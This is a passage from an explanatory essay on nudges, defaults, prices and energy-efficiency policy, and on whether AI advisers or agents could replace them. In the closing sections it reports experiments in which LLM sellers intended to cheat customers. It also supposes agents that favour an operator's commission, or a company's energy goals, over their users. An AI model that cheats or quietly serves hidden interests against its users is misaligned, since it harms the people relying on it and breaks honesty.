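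This is a good reason to doubt that the average effect is exactly zero. The blog adds that the positive true effects still average 0.26 or 0.44 in the correction models, which is less reassuring, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. A government choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

Later reviews mostly find small average effects, whose size depends on how the reviews correct for unpublished studies. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 6,327 randomised trials, including trials of financial incentives, and its average fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. Hu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges and found an average of 0.27 before correction, 0.29 after one method of correction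 and about zero after another. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies, in which researchers commit to their analysis beforehand. Preregistration limits one source of exaggeration, but this figure is not corrected for unpublished studies.

The review closest to the energy trials is Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, which reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies. The overall effect fell from 0.09 to zero after correction. When the researchers removed the models that discount small, imprecise studies, the corrected effect was 0.06 and the result was inconclusive. The effect of information fell from 0.05 to 0.001 with or without those models.

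A very small d can still represent a worthwhile saving, but only if the intervention is very cheap. If the standard deviation of household electricity use is 60% of the average, the 2% saving from home energy reports is a d of about 0.03, and a trial would need roughly 28,000 households to detect it reliably. Opower's early trials had nearly 600,000 in total, but a review dominated by much smaller studies could easily miss such an effect.

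### Effect and reach

Marteau, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond choice architecture*, argue that changing behaviour on a large scale depends on an intervention's reach (the share of the population exposed to it) as well as its effect size. As in the hidden-persuasion experiment, multiplying reach by the effect on those reached gives the average effect on everyone.

Suppose one person in five uses an advice tool, and it raises the share of good choices among users by 10 percentage points. Across the whole population, the share rises by 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. A letter sent to everyone that raised the share by 3 points would do more. For the tool to match the letter, 30% of people would have to use it.

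Low reach also makes a tool harder to test. If a trial offers the tool to a random half of the town, the difference between the two halves will be 2 points, and detecting that takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a 10-point difference. Testing only volunteers avoids the need for a larger sample but doesn't measure reach.

The Californian trials show how much reach can matter. If the 4% of invited patients who enrolled in the drug-plan study had all received the expert score, switching among everyone invited would have risen by about 0.3 percentage points. The emails about silver 94 plans raised switching by 3.1 percentage points among all the households sent them, about ten times as much. The comparison may somewhat understate the software's effect, because some of the invited patients may not have had a drug plan to switch.

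The calculation also assumes that new users would benefit as much as existing ones. If use of the tool doubled to two people in five but the new users gained only 5 points, the population gain would rise from 2 points to 3 rather than 4. New users might also benefit more than existing ones, since Bundorf and colleagues predicted larger effects on switching among the patients who had not enrolled.

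## Whether AI advice can replace standards, defaults and prices

Governments intervene in people's choices for several reasons, and better advice would address some of them more than others. A perfect AI adviser would know every relevant fact, never make a mistake and serve only its user.

| Reason for intervening | What perfect advice could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Mistakes by people who ask and believe the answer | Mistakes by people who never ask |
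| Effort and inertia | The work of comparing options | The work of asking and of switching |
| Weak follow-through | Forgetting, and having no plan | Ignoring the plan and the reminders |
| Harm to others | Ignorance of the harm | The lack of a personal reason to reduce it |
| Sellers who exploit inattention | Overpaying by people who use the advice | Overpaying by everyone else |

Real policies often combine several of these reasons. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) quotes the Australian government's case for phasing out inefficient light bulbs. The government argued that many buyers lacked the skills to compare lifetime costs, and that for others the savings were too small to justify the effort of comparing. An AI adviser could do the calculation for both groups. The government also mentioned split incentives, such as when a landlord chooses the fittings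 and the tenant pays the electricity bill. Advising the tenant would not help much in that case.

### When an informed buyer still uses too much

Suppose a household pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and generating each kilowatt-hour causes 6 cents of harm to other people through pollution. The household will use another kilowatt-hour whenever it is worth more than 20 cents to them, even though it costs society 26 cents.

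If the household would use only 450 kilowatt-hours at a price of 26 cents, the last 50 are worth between 20 and 26 cents each, or about $11.50 in total. They cost $10 to supply and cause $3 of harm, so society loses about $1.50.

A perfect adviser that served only the household would tell it to keep using all 500 kilowatt-hours. If the adviser mentioned the pollution, some people would cut back out of concern for others, but they would be giving up electricity they value at more than its price. A tax of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would give every household a reason to cut back to the right level, including those that had never thought about pollution. It would raise $27 from this household, which the government could return as a fixed payment.

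The example assumes that supplying another kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents. Allcott and Taubinsky point out that retail prices often include fixed costs, such as maintaining the network, that do not rise with use. If fixed costs made up 8 of the 20 cents, another kilowatt-hour would cost society 18 cents including the pollution. The household would be paying more than that, and so using too little. The argument for a tax therefore depends on local prices as well as on the harm from pollution.

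### Light bulbs: information, a subsidy and a ban

The US government justified its ban on traditional incandescent bulbs mainly by the money it would save buyers. It estimated that its lighting standards would save consumers $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years, while the benefit from lower carbon emissions was at most $16 billion. Allcott and Taubinsky tested whether buyers were making a mistake large enough to justify the ban. The main alternative at the time was the compact fluorescent bulb (CFL), which used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long.

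In an online experiment, 1,533 Americans received $10 and chose either one CFL or four incandescent bulbs at 15 combinations of prices. Most of the treatment group then learned that eight years of light would cost $16 with a CFL and $56 with incandescents. Everyone chose again, and the researchers carried out one randomly selected choice, so the decisions involved real money.

When the two packages cost the same, information raised the share choosing the CFL by about 12 percentage points, to 77%. On average, it raised what people would pay for the CFL by $2.30. Nearly a quarter still preferred incandescents after learning about the $40 saving. Some people dislike CFLs for reasons other than cost, such as the time they take to warm up.

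Allcott and Taubinsky then treated the change in what people would pay as the size of their original mistake, and used it to calculate how a subsidy or a ban would affect buyers' welfare.

| Policy | Change in welfare per package sold |
|---|---|
| $1 subsidy for CFLs | +$0.20 |
| $3 subsidy | +$0.26 |
| $10 subsidy | +$0.13 |
| Ban on incandescents | −$0.44 |

A small subsidy works well because it changes the choices of people who were nearly indifferent. Those who switch for the first dollar of subsidy valued the CFL about 50 cents less than the incandescents before they received information, but the information raised its value to them by $2.11, so buying it leaves them about $1.61 better off.

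The ban also affects the 4.3% of buyers who chose incandescents even when the CFL was free and the incandescents cost $10. Based on what participants said, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that these buyers would need $15 to accept a CFL. Information reduces that by only about $1.77, so the ban costs each of them around $13. Without this group, the ban would have produced a slight gain. If the assumed amount is $12 instead of $15, the ban still produces an overall loss of $0.34 per package.

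The case against the ban is not conclusive, however. A large share of informed participants valued the two packages almost equally, which is odd if they had understood the $40 saving. They may have expected to break or discard the CFL early. But Allcott and Taubinsky roughly estimate that the ban would produce a gain of $1.22 per package if these participants were still making a mistake that information did not correct. The calculation also leaves out pollution. LEDs were still rare, with 23 million sold in 2012 compared with 300 million CFLs, so the figures are a poor guide to lighting rules today.

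Allcott and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in four large home improvement stores, where research assistants surveyed 1,087 customers. A random half saw the energy costs of each type of bulb, based on their expected use, and discussed the figures with a research assistant for about three minutes. A separately drawn random half got a coupon for an extra 20% off CFLs, worth about 63 cents a bulb.

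The coupon, a small price cut, raised the share of buyers who chose CFLs by about 10 percentage points. Giving buyers information in a personal conversation raised it by 0.4 points (90% confidence interval roughly −5 to +6). The coupon may also have worked as a recommendation, since it singled out CFLs. The stores already displayed information about energy use, so the conversation may have added little.

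### Comparing measures across many studies

The light bulb result does not seem to hold for appliances in general. *Meta-analysis on comparative impact of behavioral, information, and monetary interventions* (Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies of whether people buy, or would pay more for, efficient appliances. It reports effects on a standard scale similar to a correlation, where zero means no effect.

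| Measure | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Labels | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Rebates | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Subsidies | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

Information and money therefore had similar average effects, while loans had no detectable effect in the three studies that tested them. But we can't infer much about larger rebates from the average one, and many of the studies measured hypothetical choices. Those studies found effects 0.13 higher than studies of actual purchases did, a gap nearly twice the overall average effect of 0.07. When Khanna and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences between studies, rebates had an effect 0.08 larger than information. That difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), so rebates could well be more effective.

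Rebates can also waste money. Khanna and colleagues describe an American programme in which about 70% of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought an efficient appliance anyway, and another 15% to 20% only shifted their purchase by a few weeks. Some buyers used the money for models with more features, and energy use did not fall meaningfully. Standards may have a larger effect. In one European study, minimum standards and labels together raised the market share of efficient fridges and freezers by 15 to 38 percentage points, more than labels did alone.

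For home energy use, money seems to have a clearer advantage. *Behavioral, Information, and Monetary Interventions to Reduce Energy Consumption in Households* (Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues, 2025) analysed 192 studies covering 6.5 million households. Monetary incentives had the largest average effect, followed by some motivational and information measures. Some combinations of measures also did well. The average effect of all measures was 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.13 after adjusting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The paper translates this into a reduction in energy use of roughly 4% to 6%.

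Prices may work better for daily energy use because a household faces them every time it turns something on, whereas a rebate affects one purchase and may require paperwork. Electricity prices can also rise when demand is highest. Hardaker and colleagues reviewed measures without incentives, found an average effect of about zero, and suggest that climate policy should shift towards incentives. Because their data did not include incentives, the 2025 review provides better support for that suggestion.

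### How much defaults can do

*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income members of Medicare's drug programme. They can join certain plans for free and pay only a few dollars per prescription, so the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. For example, six of the nine free plans in New York in 2009 covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Medicare assigns each new member a free plan at random, and members can switch in any month. Only 16% opted out at the start, and after five years 55% had never made an active choice.

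When a plan's premium rises above the subsidy, members have to pay to keep it, and many are moved by default to another plan chosen at random instead of staying where they are. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared plans just above and just below the cut-off and found that the new default raised switching from almost zero to 97%, although some members could have kept their old plan for as little as $2 a month. By comparison, the Wisconsin letter raised switching by about 10 percentage points.

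But people can stay with a default that suits them badly. Members whose default changed spent 6.4% less on drugs on average, and those who ended up in one of the plans that fitted them worst spent 12.6% less. Some may have switched to cheaper drugs that worked just as well, but the declines were pronounced for valuable drugs for chronic conditions. Even so, people in their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make their own choice than people in their best-fitting plan.

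People with more to lose were not much more likely to leave their plans, which suggests that effort was not the main obstacle. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people act when something draws their attention to their plan, largely regardless of what is at stake. This is a problem for any optional adviser, because the people with the worst plans may be hardly more likely than anyone else to consult it.

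AI could also use each member's prescription records to help Medicare choose a default plan that covers those drugs. The calculation would be similar to the one in the Wisconsin letter, but members would benefit without having to read anything.

Retirement saving shows how the effect of a default can shrink over time. Many American employers enrol new staff in a savings plan unless they opt out. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year contributions suggests that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the paper's full long-run estimate is only 0.6%.

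One reason is that people without automatic enrolment caught up. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* gives an example in which 80% of workers hired before the policy had joined within 20 months. Many employees in Choi and colleagues' study also left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people cashed out 42% of their balances when they left. The long-run estimate assumes that workers behave the same way in each later job, but the general pattern is plausible because job changes are common in the United States.

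People also reject some defaults. When an employer set the default contribution at 12% of income, 75% of employees had opted out a year after joining, according to Beshears, Guo and colleagues in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*. They may have reacted faster than the Medicare members because a large deduction appears on every payslip.

An AI adviser might add to a savings default by warning people about the cost of cashing out when they leave a job. Choi and colleagues instead suggest making old savings harder to withdraw, or carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next job. Those changes would also affect people who ignored the warning.

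### The case for relying on advice

Allcott and Taubinsky write that the ideal remedy for ignorance and inattention would be a powerful, costless way to inform the whole country. AI may come closer to this than anything else built so far.

Advice can be tailored to people with different needs, such as the air-conditioner buyers in Florida and Washington. It also would not force CFLs on the few people who strongly disliked them, who accounted for the ban's overall loss in the light bulb calculation. People can reject advice that misjudges what they value, but they cannot buy a banned product even if they need it.

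Tailoring advice to each person used to take a lot of work, as it did for the Wisconsin letters. An AI system can do the same calculation from a photograph of a person's prescriptions, explain what a deductible is, and answer the same question as often as the person likes. Being able to ask again is valuable, although people often cannot tell whether an explanation is sound.

Cheap advice may not be enough to change what people buy. In the light bulb experiments, research assistants in the stores gave shoppers a tailored calculation and a friendly explanation, with no detectable effect on purchases. Information did change choices online, where people compared two products with few distractions. AI advice seems more likely to work if it appears while someone is comparing a few options on a screen than if they have to remember it in a busy shop.

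### The case for directive measures, and how they fail

The strongest argument for using standards, defaults and prices is that they reach people who never ask for help. A standard applies to every appliance on sale, and an electricity tax changes the price even for someone who has never thought about electricity. Britain's rule against charging renewing insurance customers more than new ones protects people who do not open their renewal notice. By contrast, only 4% of the patients in California who were invited to try software for choosing a drug plan enrolled. People who are ill, busy or uncomfortable with technology may have the most to gain from help and still not look for it.

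This argument assumes that the government has chosen a good measure. The largest American home energy-efficiency programme weatherises houses, for example by adding insulation. An experimental evaluation covering more than 30,000 households found that every $100 spent on this work saved about $50 of energy. Engineering models had predicted savings of about $125.

Extra warmth does not seem to explain the missing savings, because the evaluation found no evidence of significantly higher indoor temperatures. Even after counting wider benefits to society, the average return was about −9.5% a year. More generally, Berretta, Furgeson and colleagues (2021) note in *Residential energy efficiency interventions* that engineering models often overestimate the effects of home improvements on energy use.

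Officials can therefore be as badly informed as the people they want to help, and their mistakes affect many households at once. Advice based on the same engineering models would also have been wrong, but households could have ignored it. A better reason for a directive measure is evidence from a trial or a well-designed natural experiment that it produces the promised benefit, including for people who would have chosen differently.

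### An AI agent that acts for its user

An AI agent can take actions, such as filling in forms and making payments, as well as giving advice. A user could authorise one to do different amounts of the work:

| What the agent may do | What it resembles | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare options and report back | Information | Choose and switch |
| Name the best option and switch on approval | A recommendation | Approve the switch |
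| Switch unless the user objects | A default | Notice mistakes in time |
| Switch within agreed limits without asking | A default | Set the limits and check the results |

AI agents that can act for users could largely solve the problem of inertia. A Medicare member could sign up once, and an agent would check the plans every autumn and switch the member to a better one when it appeared. An agent could also help people who intend to save but don't follow through, by moving money into savings every payday. In both cases, users would choose their own default, which leaves them freer than a default chosen by the government.

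The Medicare evidence suggests that few users would notice a bad decision by an AI agent. If people rarely leave a randomly chosen plan that fails to cover their drugs, they may also stay in a bad plan chosen by an AI agent. Having the agent ask for approval would help only if people read the request, and after twenty good suggestions many would probably approve the next one without reading it.

Agents would also do little for people who never set one up, and could make them worse off. If agents moved their users to a new insurer every year, fewer loyal customers would be left to fund the discounts for new ones, and insurers might raise prices for those who stayed. A rule that protects everyone at renewal would therefore still be useful.

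An agent would not solve the pollution problem either. If its goal is to save its user money, it will count the $100 electricity bill and ignore the $30 of harm. A tax would add the cost of that harm to the price, and the agent would respond to it automatically. Agents could make such taxes more effective, because they would respond to small price changes that people overlook.

### Who sets the agent's goals and who pays for it

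Several parties can influence what an agent tries to achieve. The developer trains the model, the company offering the service gives it instructions, and the user adds their own. The user may see only their own instructions.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments on delegation in markets where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not, as with car repairs. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and solving it was worth 10 points to them. A treatment that fixed either problem cost the seller 6 points, and one that fixed only a small problem cost 2.

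Honest treatment creates an average gain of 6 points per customer, because it costs 4 on average. Always using the cheap treatment creates an average gain of 3, because it works only half the time. But a selfish seller will always use the cheap treatment if customers cannot hold the seller responsible.

When LLMs played both buyers and sellers and the sellers were not liable for failures, no transactions succeeded. The sellers set aggressive prices and intended to cheat, and the buyers did not trust them. Giving the sellers a goal that included other people's interests reduced the cheating.

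Most human sellers delegated to an LLM when they could, and more did when they could choose its goal. The two most popular goals were to maximise the seller's own profit and the total gain. When customers could see the goals, sellers whose LLMs had goals that included other people's interests won business from the rest, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. This improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden.

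The experiments suggest that disclosing an agent's goals can help, but Erlei tested agents that sold to people rather than agents that bought for them. The disclosed goals were also accurate and easy to understand. A real company could say that its agent aims to save customers money and still instruct it to favour certain sellers when the savings are similar. Users would need some way to check the stated goal, such as an independent test of what the agent buys.

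How an AI agent's operator earns its money gives a clue about its incentives. Suppose a customer pays $500 for insurance. One insurer offers the same cover for $400 and pays no commission, while another charges $440 and pays the operator $60. An agent that serves the customer would choose the first and save them $100. An agent that serves the operator would choose the second, and the customer might be pleased to save $60 without knowing they could have saved another $40.

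An agent that took no commission and charged the customer a $30 fee would leave them $70 better off, more than the free agent would. Some people would still choose the free one because they can see the fee but not the commission. Paying the operator the same amount for every switch would remove the reason to favour one insurer but encourage switches that the customer does not need.

An employer or government could pay for the agent instead, but might have goals of its own. An electricity company that has to reduce its customers' energy use could offer them a free agent to control their heating, and set it to save more energy than the customers would want. The company would be acting within the permission customers gave it, and they might blame the weather for their cold homes.

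Disclosure would help people who read and understand it. Legal liability could also protect those who do not, by making the operator pay when its agent buys something clearly unsuitable. In Erlei's experiments, markets with only human participants worked better when sellers had to solve the customer's problem. For an agent that buys insurance, the difficulty would be deciding what counts as unsuitable, since a policy that looked sensible when it was bought can turn out badly after a flood.
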